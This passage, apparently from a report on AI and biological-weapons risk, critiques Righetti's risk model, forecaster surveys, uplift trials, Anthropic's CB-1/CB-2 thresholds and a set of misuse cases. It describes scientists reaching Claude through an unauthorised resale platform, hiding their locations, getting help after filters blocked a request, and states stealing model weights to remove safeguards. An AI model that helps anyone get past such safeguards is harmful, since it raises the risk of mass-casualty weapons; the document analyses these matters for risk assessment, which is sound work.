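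He estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM graduates), and everyone else.

The evidence for these inputs is uneven. Degree statistics give a reasonable count of people, and natural epidemics give some idea of the number of deaths. Experts disagree strongly about how many people have the skill, and estimates of the share who would try depend mostly on judgement.

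The skill estimate accounts for people giving up. Of those willing to spend a month on such a project, Righetti thinks about 32 percent would continue for three months and 8 percent for a year. An AI that helped only the most persistent people would therefore add few successes. To make a large difference, it would have to help people who would otherwise stop after a few months.

In his main AI scenario, a trial finds that AI raises from 1 to 11 percent the share of STEM graduates who can complete a demanding virology task within three months. Security experts also rate the attack plans that graduates write with AI as "satisfactory", and nobody adds new safeguards in response.

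If AI meets both conditions, the estimated chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent a year (90 percent interval 0.02 to 1.4) to about 1 percent (0.15 to 13). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). If AI also helps people find new pathogens, the chance of an epidemic is only slightly higher, at 1.3 percent, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year because he assumes those pathogens would be deadlier.

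### Working through the arithmetic

This table multiplies the figures in his summary. An arrow marks a change between the baseline and the main AI scenario.

| | Biology doctorates | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past the other obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
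| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years | 6 → 12 | 2 → 44 | 0.7 → 13 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, at 20% per attack | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.04% → 0.87% | 0.01% → 0.26% |

The last row adds up to 0.17 percent without the AI gains and 1.4 percent with them.

The original summary labels the third row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". This must be a mistake, because the detailed section gives nearly the same figures (65, 26 and 26 percent) as success rates. Taking the label literally gives 0.17 percent for the baseline, which happens to be close to the published result, but 2.4 percent for the AI scenario, more than twice the published result. The report's text gives a different success rate, 50 percent, for less trained people who already have the laboratory skill, which would put the AI scenario at about 2 percent.

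Rounding explains most of the gap between these products and the published 0.15 and 1.05 percent. Using 26 percent from the detailed section instead of 33 percent gives 0.16 and 1.14 percent. The 20 percent chance that an attack becomes an epidemic is also rounded, since the three judgements behind it multiply to 16 percent. Righetti also takes the median of 100,000 simulation runs, each of which draws every input at random from a range. With lopsided ranges, that median need not equal the product of the central values.

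The gap is larger for deaths. He assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, and 0.15 percent of that is 3,750 a year, compared with his estimate of 2,000. A few extremely deadly epidemics raise the average. He uses a skewed curve called a lognormal distribution, on which his range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths has a median of only about 1 million. His estimate of 2,000 is the median of the simulated results, so it mostly reflects these more typical epidemics.

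However, expected deaths should be a mean. If the simulated results also follow a lognormal curve, his intervals imply means of about 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 58,000 in the AI scenario, both roughly four times the published figures. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. The published baseline of 2,000 is therefore not comparable with the mean of 250,000 deaths a year from natural pandemics.

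In the table's baseline, people with biology doctorates contribute about 70 percent of the risk, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted. In the AI scenario, STEM graduates contribute more than 60 percent. The other two groups correspond roughly to low-capability actors, and their yearly chance of causing an epidemic rises about twentyfold, from 0.05 percent to 1.1 percent. The present danger from untrained people is therefore lower than the headline figures suggest, but AI could increase it by a larger factor.

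### Putting the trial's result into the model

The estimate of 1 percent a year applies only if AI meets both conditions, and the novice trial found no evidence that the models of mid-2025 met the first. Hong and colleagues found that the share of people who completed the core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with LLMs than without them. The margin of error includes a gain of up to about 6 points, which is less than the 10 points in the scenario. The trial's tasks were also easier than the one in the scenario, although participants had only eight weeks.

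A rough alternative is to use the trial's ratio. In the combined analysis, LLMs made success on a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely. Applying this ratio to STEM graduates and everyone else, and leaving the rest of the table unchanged, raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.17 to 0.20 percent. At the upper limit of the estimate, a ratio of 2.62, the chance rises to 0.26 percent. AI as capable as the models in the trial would thus add between zero and 0.09 percentage points a year, with a central estimate of 0.02.

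The figure is probably higher for late-2026 models. In his METR essay, Righetti adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

### The reviewers' estimates

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft of the model in March and April 2025 and gave their own figures for each input.

| | Chance of an epidemic per year | Expected deaths per year |
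|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.05% | 2,000 → 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 |
| The six experts | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 |

The reviewers expected AI to add about half as much risk as Righetti did. One reason is that the median expert thought AI would raise the number of people able to make a virus to 350,000, while Righetti estimated 981,000. The experts' median estimates also include a threefold rise in the chance of an epidemic but a much smaller rise in deaths. This is possible because each median was taken separately, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on another.

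The broad agreement is weaker support than it seems because all 11 reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own. He tried to recruit experts with different published views, which helps, but people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. The reviewers' individual answers varied much more than the medians, and on some inputs one reviewer's entire 90 percent range lay above another's.

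### A survey before the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a larger 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI had matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

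Most respondents did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3, they found that it already had. It is doubtful that this makes 1.5 percent the experts' estimate of the present risk.

An overall estimate of 0.3 percent averages over every possible future, including those in which AI passes the test. If the risk in those futures is 1.5 percent, their total probability can be at most 20 percent, because 20 percent of 1.5 percent is already 0.3 percent. An expert who gave both estimates and then learned of o3's score would have to raise the overall estimate to 1.5 percent or decide that the score mattered less than expected. The second response seems more reasonable, because people who think a capability is years away may imagine it arriving alongside many other things that make AI dangerous, and o3 reached the score without all of them.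 When the institute surveyed another panel after o3's release, the median was again 0.3 percent.

The median expert in the survey put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but at 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. That reduction equals about 90 percent of the increase from AI, though part of it may come from the baseline risk, because checks on DNA orders would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. The lower estimate also assumes that the safeguards work. For the full effect, the most capable models would have to stay closed, so that nobody could download one and remove its protections.

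### Forecasts before and after the trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of the novice trial.

| | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
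| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small, so chance could partly explain the differences between them.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median started lower, at 0.18 percent, and fell to 0.10 percent.

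That change is small given how surprising this was. Much of the risk from human-caused outbreaks doesn't come from novices, so someone worried mainly about laboratory accidents or trained attackers had no reason to revise their estimate much.

The forecasters' answers about stronger results fit this explanation. They gave a median risk of 0.7 percent if 25 percent of people with LLMs succeeded in a repeat trial, against 5 percent of people without them. If 50 percent of those with LLMs succeeded, the median was 1.3 percent. By these estimates, a fivefold gain in success would slightly more than double the risk, and a tenfold gain would roughly quadruple it.

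Splitting the 0.3 percent into two parts gives nearly the same figures. If 0.2 percentage points come from accidents and other causes that don't depend on novices, and 0.1 points rise in proportion to novices' success, then five times the success gives 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 percent, and ten times gives 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 percent. This is only a guide, because group medians need not follow such a formula, but it suggests that the forecasters attributed about a third of the risk to people whom AI could help in this way.

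They did not expect a large gain soon. After learning the 2025 result, they predicted that 7 percent of people with LLMs would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Experts in the earlier survey badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on written tests, so these forecasts may also be too low.

### Comparing the studies

| Study | Events counted | Severity threshold | Starting estimate | With stronger AI |
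|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Attacks by individuals and very small groups | 10,000 deaths | 0.15% a year | 1.05% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Accidents and attacks | More than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% in 2028 | 1.25% to 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues | Accidents and attacks | 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% in 2028, then 0.2% | 0.7% to 1.3% |

Raising the death threshold from 10,000 to 100,000 would barely change Righetti's result, because about 95 percent of the epidemics in his model that kill at least 10,000 people kill more than 100,000. Only about 5 percent kill at least 10 million, the threshold used earlier for natural pandemics, so using that threshold would lower the yearly chance to roughly 0.008 percent at baseline and 0.05 percent in the AI scenario.

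Including accidents has a larger effect. The working estimate for research-related pandemics was 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year, even counting only those that kill at least 10 million people, so accidents alone could account for the forecasters' entire 0.3 percent. The forecasters presumably thought accidents were rarer than that. In any case, their 0.3 percent includes accidents, so it is not an estimate of the risk from terrorism alone, and adding it to a separate estimate for accidents would count accidents twice.

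The starting estimates also mean different things. Righetti's is for a world in which AI has not met his conditions, while a forecast for 2028 includes whatever progress in AI the forecaster expects by then. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.5 percent therefore leaves out the part of AI's contribution that the 0.3 percent already includes.

### How many people would try

The share of people who would try is the weakest input, and the results for STEM graduates and for everyone else are proportional to it. Righetti counts someone as trying if they spend at least a month on the project. For STEM graduates he uses 0.03 per million a year, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

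His own evidence supports a lower figure. He notes that 13 people pursued biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024, and that about half of those whose education is known had a degree. This is 0.01 per million graduates a year, but few of these people wanted an epidemic. Judging by the case histories, two graduates in 30 years might have tried to cause one, which is only 0.003 per million a year.

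The other main comparison is with plots to assassinate US presidents, which Righetti thinks may be about as common as attempts to cause an epidemic. His main text puts them at 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million people a year. This appears to be an error, because 32 is the total number of known plots since the Second World War. The adult population averaged about 175 million over that period, so the rate is one per 400 million person-years. His appendix gives this correct figure, which is 0.0025 per million people a year, or 32 times lower than the rate in the main text. The appendix ends with an overall estimate of one in a billion, or 0.001 per million, a thirtieth of the value in the model.

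The known cases may understate the rate of attempts, because many plots never become public. The superforecasters who reviewed the model chose rates about three times his. Answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's larger survey were higher still, but some respondents had evidently misjudged the scale. Two gave a figure of one in a thousand, which would mean 20,000 attempts a year by STEM graduates.

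Here is what the table of inputs gives under different assumptions:

| Willingness to try | Baseline | AI scenario | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Righetti's summary | 0.17% | 1.4% | 1.2 points |
| The same, but AI makes nobody more willing | 0.17% | 0.8% | 0.6 points |
| STEM graduates and everyone else a tenth as willing | 0.13% | 0.35% | 0.2 points |
| STEM graduates and everyone else ten times as willing | 0.65% | 11% | 10 points |

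The highest case is hard to believe. It implies about 26 attempts a year if people who would fail are as likely to try as people who would succeed, and investigators should have found many more traces of attempts than they have. Even the values in the summary imply between two and three attempts a year, mostly by people without a science degree. The case in which people are a tenth as willing to try fits the known record better. There, AI adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic, even if it meets both of Righetti's conditions.

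The second row isolates an assumption that no laboratory trial can test. Righetti doubles the share of STEM graduates and others who would try, reasoning that more people would attempt something if they knew AI made success likely. This doubling accounts for almost half of the added risk. Three reviewers considered a similar increase, and at least one rejected it as too speculative. Combined with the modest uplift from the novice trial, doubling the share who would try would add about 0.1 points a year, five times as much as the uplift alone.

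It is unclear whether AI has any such effect. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that terrorists are more likely to use AI for conventional attacks, and reports that Islamic State has given its supporters a guide to AI tools. If AI makes bombings easier too, people who want to kill may have even less reason to attempt a biological attack. But CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, warns that chatbots could help extremists recruit people and that lone attackers might use them to radicalise themselves. That could increase the number of attackers of every kind, including the few who want an epidemic.

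Officials have both overestimated and underestimated terrorists' intent. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point covers the lessons of past hype about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. According to the same article, senior US officials received many warnings about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001 but were preoccupied with hostile states.

Skill and willingness also reinforce each other. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year when only the share of STEM graduates with the laboratory skill rises, to 10 percent. They stay below 33,000 when only the share willing to try rises, to one per million. When both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A trial that measures only skill could therefore miss most of the increase in expected deaths if AI also encourages people to try.

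### Other problems with multiplying estimates

Multiplying several guesses can give a result that is too low even if each guess looks reasonable. People hesitate to give probabilities close to 100 percent, and small underestimates compound. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of passing each of five stages, the chance of passing all five is 59 percent. An analyst who puts each stage at 70 percent gets 17 percent.

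Success at one stage may also make success at the next more likely, because someone who succeeds at difficult laboratory work is probably more capable or determined than average. Righetti therefore raised his estimate of the chance of getting past the later obstacles. One reviewer objected that a good scientist can be terrible at keeping a plot secret, so it's unclear how large the adjustment should be.

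Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can also underestimate the risk by ignoring alternative ways past an obstacle, since a person needs only one of them to work. If three independent options each have a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 49 percent. Including the alternatives raises the estimate less if they tend to fail together, for example because the same investigation would uncover all of them. A model that leaves out an obstacle, however, will overestimate the risk.

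The chance that an attack becomes an epidemic is nearly as uncertain as the number of attempts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's larger survey, answers to a related question clustered at opposite extremes. Righetti therefore gave them little weight and relied more on private conversations with experts. This may have improved the estimate, but it means others cannot check it.

### The case against putting numbers on rare attacks

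Some experts think this kind of calculation is misguided. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis*, a paper by Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox that Righetti cites, objects that engineers developed these methods for machines. Unlike a machine, an attacker can compare options and may know things about them that the analyst does not. A published estimate could also change the probability it describes, by drawing attention to a threat or prompting a government to guard against it.

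A second objection is that nobody can check the results. At the baseline rate of 0.15 percent a year, the chance of 20 years without an epidemic is 97 percent. At the AI scenario's 1.05 percent, it is 81 percent, so two decades of experience would hardly distinguish the two. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions answered within months or a few years, and their skill may not extend to events this rare. Experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions, as Righetti acknowledges.

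The inputs may also be too poor to use. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available research and found it early-stage and often speculative. The novice trial has since supplied better evidence on laboratory skill, but not on intent. One of Righetti's reviewers complained that the process seemed to compound errors, and added, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

Detailed numbers for one scenario can also make it seem more important than the alternatives. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes former US defence official Rebecca Hersman and biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson, who think the field is "overly focused" on the lone terrorist with a virus. Righetti says clearly that his model covers only this threat, but people who repeat the headline figure may leave that out.

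The usual alternative is to describe probabilities in words. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), for example, uses a scale from British intelligence assessments to judge that AI help with planning is "likely or probable" to raise two of the three quantities that determine expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. Words work well for describing the direction of a change, but much less well for the probability of a rare event. In a 2024 assessment that Righetti cites, the lowest category, "remote", covers 0 to 5 percent. Every central estimate in the three studies falls into that category, with or without better AI. A reader who saw only the word "remote" could not tell that one analyst thought the risk had risen sevenfold.

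A government that spends nothing on a threat, or a company that delays a model because of it, is acting on some view of how likely the threat is, even if it never gives a number. Writing that view down as separate inputs lets other people find the part they disagree with. For example, nobody could have spotted the error in the rate of assassination plots in a report that only called such attacks "very unlikely".

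*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes combining the two approaches. Experts would first describe in detail how a harm might occur, and analysts would then estimate its frequency and cost. The paper uses a standard insurance model in which events arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size. The simplest version assumes that the size of a loss is unrelated to when events occur. This is questionable for terrorism, because an attack may lead governments to prepare for the next one.

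The objection that attackers adapt applies most to the estimate of how many people would try. It applies much less to estimates of laboratory skill, which researchers can measure, or of deaths, for which natural epidemics provide some evidence. This is a reason to present the result as a set of cases for different levels of willingness, as in the table above, instead of as a single probability.

Very uncertain numbers can still be useful for some decisions. Righetti values the 12,000 deaths a year that AI adds in his main scenario at about $100 billion, using the US government's figure for a life saved. If that were a hundred times too high, preventing the increase would still be worth $1 billion a year, which is enough to justify a cheap safeguard. The calculation cannot settle whether to adopt a safeguard with larger drawbacks, such as withholding a model that would speed up medical research,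 because a hundredfold error could change the answer.

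## Allowing for skilled users of AI and for AI's effect on the other sources

Critics of novice trials point out that an estimate limited to beginners could miss most of the risk that AI adds. In the novice trial, AI made beginners an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed. Under Righetti's baseline figures, the same ratio for people with biology doctorates would add 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, compared with 0.02 points for everyone else. Nobody has measured the ratio for people with doctorates, and it could be lower because they already know much of what an LLM can tell them. But their chance of success without AI is so much higher that even a ratio of 1.2 would add about as much risk as 1.42 does for everyone else.

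Righetti's model also leaves out states and large organisations. In CTC Sentinel (2022), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argued that the most significant new risks come largely from knowledgeable insiders, groups backed by hostile states, and people who experiment irresponsibly with new biotechnology. The last group would cause accidents, so AI that helps skilled people could raise the risk from research as well as from attacks.

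### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack or accident as a chain of steps, all of which have to happen. In their model, weak actors greatly outnumber strong ones. An actor's chance of success at each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest to nearly certain for the strongest. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the expected number of successes in a group is:

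expected successes = number of actors × (chance of success per step)^(number of steps)

To use invented figures, suppose that 10,000 weak actors each have a 20 percent chance at every step, and 10 strong actors each have an 80 percent chance:

| Steps in the chain | Successes by weak actors | Successes by strong actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.026 | 1.7 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 49% |
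| 3 | 80 | 5.1 | 94% |

The totals are unrealistically high because the example assumes that everyone tries, but the shares illustrate the two main results. When the chain is long, a strong actor is probably responsible, even though weak actors outnumber strong ones a thousand to one. Weak actors quickly overtake strong ones when the chain is short.

Suppose AI raises the chance of success at each step of the eight-step chain from 20 to 30 percent for weak actors and from 80 to 90 percent for strong ones. Strong actors would then account for about 80 percent of the added successes, even though their expected successes would rise only 2.6-fold, to 4.3, while the weak actors' would rise 26-fold, to 0.66. If AI instead did three of the eight steps for everyone, leaving five, the two groups would have about the same number of expected successes.

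The model doesn't explain who would want to attack, and the most powerful actors may have the most to lose. As with other estimates that multiply the probabilities of several stages, assuming the stages are independent can also make weak actors look less dangerous than they are.

Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one matters most. If someone has a 50 percent chance of success at each of four steps and a 0.1 percent chance at a fifth, their overall chance is about 0.006 percent. Perfect help with the four easier steps would raise it sixteenfold, to 0.1 percent, but raising it further would require making the fifth step easier.

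Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step, finding out how a new organism spreads, is this hard. Spread depends mostly on the organism's surroundings, he writes, so even a superintelligent AI could not work it out from the organism's design, and learning it would take slow, expensive work in the physical world. He concludes that only a well-resourced group acting deliberately could create a new organism capable of a global catastrophe. Montague describes Sandberg and Nelson as concluding that weak actors pose most of the danger, but their own summary gives that result only for short chains.

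Montague's argument is a good reason to doubt that better designs on a computer would lead directly to better weapons. But he estimates, rather than measures, that the step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, and his argument covers new organisms, not known diseases. He expects known diseases to be easier to control because doctors already understand them. That is often true, but the Ebola epidemic of 2026 has killed more than 6,000 people even though scientists already knew the virus. An event can also pass a threshold of 10,000 deaths without being the kind of catastrophe he has in mind.

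The argument from tacit knowledge is much weaker for trained people than for beginners. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the bioengineer Drew Endy compares laboratory work to a trade that people learn through something like an apprenticeship. Working biologists have already completed that training.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Some of the most detailed public evidence on trained people comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a report on their abilities and safeguards, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

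- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
- **CB-2** concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

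Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. As a precaution, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, although it finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model has. This decision doesn't show that AI has turned science graduates into capable attackers.

A trained biologist working alone with a known pathogen fits neither CB-1 nor CB-2 well, because the first is about people with less training and the second is about new weapons. The safeguards for CB-1 also restrict what the biologist can get from a public model, but a model that falls short of CB-2 could still be useful to them.

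### Trials with trained biologists

One of Anthropic's exercises used a beneficial task to test whether AI could replace specialist knowledge. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using LLMs, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant diseases and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent experts estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, at least ten times the four person-days that each team spent.

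The ranking is weaker evidence than the time saved. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places by chance a fifth of the time. Every team also used Mythos 5, so we cannot tell from the exercise how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The time saved is an estimate, because nobody did the task without AI.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with a later model, Mythos 5.1, and published the results in September 2026. This time the two specialist teams did slightly better than the three generalist teams, but the graders could not reliably tell their work apart. The best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Specialists noticed a technical trade-off that the model had not mentioned. Seven of the nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without AI. Together, the two exercises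 suggest that AI greatly narrows the gap between a good biologist and a specialist on a planning task.

Anthropic also tested more directly whether AI could help with an attack. In a trial of Mythos 5, five teams made plans on paper for a biological catastrophe. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an expert in operations and a practised LLM user. The teams said the model gave them moderate to high help at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic describes no comparison group, so the trial measures how helpful the teams found the model, which may differ from how much it improved their work. A similar chemical trial had a comparison group, but it included only three of the ten chemists.

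Experts who probed Mythos 5.1 for dangerous uses rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could offer). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. None of Anthropic's experts has yet given any model a 4.

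The reviewers found similar weaknesses in both models, which mostly recombined published ideas, proposed plans that were too optimistic, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. An expert is therefore likely to get more from them than a beginner, as Anthropic found in its chemical tests of Mythos 5. Better software and instructions could fix some of these weaknesses.

AI is also good at designing biological molecules on a computer, which has raised concern about AI-designed viruses. In a harmless design test, Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field. The model's average result was better than three-quarters of theirs, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human design. But a molecule with one desirable property is much simpler than a virus that can survive and spread. Anthropic also could not test in a laboratory whether the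 designs from its expert exercises would work.

### How Anthropic reaches its judgement

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that it could probably speed up expert teams working on a novel weapon and materially raise their chance of success. Both conclusions can be true because a model that could not replace a world-leading specialist can still help a team that already has one.

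Anthropic rates the risk of a catastrophe from novel weapons as low but higher than for any previous model. It gives no probability, so a comparison of yearly risks cannot use this rating directly. Anthropic again judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 but kept the stronger safeguards.

Outside reviewers of the September results agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but criticised how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The decision depends mostly on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Anthropic let outside organisations examine the model for some other dangers but disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. The reviewers also suspected that one computer test underestimated the model, because they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times its resources.

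The first criticism seems especially serious because the chemists' scores ranged from 0 to the level of a knowledgeable specialist. With so few people, replacing one or two could change the overall result. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, but it restricted the model despite finding it below the threshold, which suggests that this interest did not determine its decision.

Companies' risk judgements are hard to compare over time or with each other. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report, so two of the company's judgements from the same year may use different thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity but gives no rating for biology, which is not evidence that the biological risk is low.

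### Five cases of possible misuse

Actual use of the models provides a different kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

| Apparent user | Research | Why the purpose was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists using an unauthorised resale platform | Gain-of-function research on a virus | It could help with vaccines, but a military institute was to carry it out |
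| A researcher with credible institutional ties | Research on an animal virus with pandemic potential | It could help identify dangerous natural strains, but could also create them |
| An applicant for a grant at a state-linked laboratory | How certain viruses cause disease | The plan was to weaken a virus, but the knowledge could also help strengthen one |
| A researcher with state support | Compounds from animal venoms | The stated goal was new medicines, but some of the compounds could harm people |
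| A researcher in a national programme | Redesigned toxins | The stated goals were largely medical, but progress reports were deliberately vague |

Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and does not claim that any of them intended harm. They hid their locations, but this is weak evidence of bad intent, because Anthropic does not offer its service in those regions and anyone there who wanted Claude for ordinary research would also have had a reason to hide theirs. The deliberately vague reports are more suspicious, although a scientist might also be vague to protect unpublished work or follow secrecy rules.

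The scientists may not know what their research is for. Anthropic says that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Reading their messages would not have revealed the programme's purpose.

Claude's help varied from case to case. Its filters blocked the first grant request, but the same research group later got editorial help. In the second case, the researcher could use only weaker models, which mostly gave clerical help with planning and data. In the third, a newer model drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. The filters mostly let the venom and toxin work through, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

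The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, goes further than the evidence from these cases. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), is more accurate because it includes the word "possible".

Counting the five cases as attacks would badly distort an estimate, because Anthropic reports no release, no finished weapon and no stated plan to hurt anyone. In Righetti's model, an attack has about a 20 percent chance of becoming an epidemic, so five attacks would have produced one epidemic, on average, in the nine months the report covers. The venoms and toxins could not have started an epidemic. None of the users was a low-capability actor, so the cases provide no evidence about how many amateurs want to attack.

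The cases also do not show how common such research is, because Anthropic selected notable examples. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases do show that scientists with state support want to use advanced AI for research that could be dangerous, though Anthropic does not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

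### State programmes

The US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, cited in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), concludes that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such programmes already have trained staff, laboratories and money, so AI would mainly save them time. Anthropic thinks access to advanced AI could speed them up, but publishes no estimate of how much.

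Public safeguards would not necessarily stop a state. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that tried hard would have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model's files. In June 2026 it did not believe states were prioritizing such attempts.

More capable weapons programmes would not necessarily make pandemics more likely. Montague notes that these programmes have often chosen agents that do not spread, because such agents are easier to control. A government that released a contagious disease would also endanger its own population. A state programme may therefore be more likely to cause a pandemic by accident than by deliberate attack. The accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979 came from a state programme.

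Deliberate state attacks need a separate entry in any total, because the historical record of lone attackers provides almost no evidence about them.

### Natural pandemics and treatments

AI probably won't have much effect soon on how often viruses pass from animals to people, which depends on farming, hunting and land use. But it could reduce deaths by helping scientists notice outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. Anthropic predicts that AI will help develop many new treatments rapidly, but the company sells the technology.

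The crop exercises are some evidence that AI speeds up the planning of protective research. A plan still has to work in the laboratory, and a new vaccine then needs human trials, factories to make it and people willing to take it. Only a few European countries have used the H5 influenza vaccine they already have, and designing vaccines faster would not change that. The idea that AI will greatly reduce pandemic deaths is therefore still conjecture.

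AI's possible benefit is big enough to include in a comparison. If AI cut deaths from natural pandemics by a tenth (an invented figure) from their average since 1950, it would save 25,000 lives a year. That is about half of the mean of roughly 50,000 deaths a year that AI adds in Righetti's main scenario. Better vaccines would also save lives after an accident or an attack, so the same reduction should apply to the average harm from every source.

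Safeguards against misuse can delay these benefits. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. An update in August 2026 reduced these diversions by about 85 percent, mostly for health and educational questions, but professional biology and drug development remained restricted. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos model. How much AI helps in the next pandemic may depend partly on how quickly these organisations get approval.

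### Laboratory accidents

AI could increase the number of laboratory accidents by making risky experiments easier to plan and fund. The September cases are direct evidence that scientists already use it for this kind of work. They don't show that laboratories are doing more experiments as a result, since writing grant applications faster doesn't increase the available money, staff or laboratory space.

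Automation could raise or lower the risk of laboratory accidents, and its overall effect is still conjecture. *Self-driving* laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, would keep people away from some pathogens. That might prevent many infections, because procedural errors caused most of those that Blacksell and colleagues reviewed. But *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* points out that researchers have traditionally had safety training and been responsible for their own and their colleagues' safety. A laboratory with fewer people might also have nobody to notice a leak. Small quantities are less reassuring in biology than in chemistry, because organisms can multiply after they escape.

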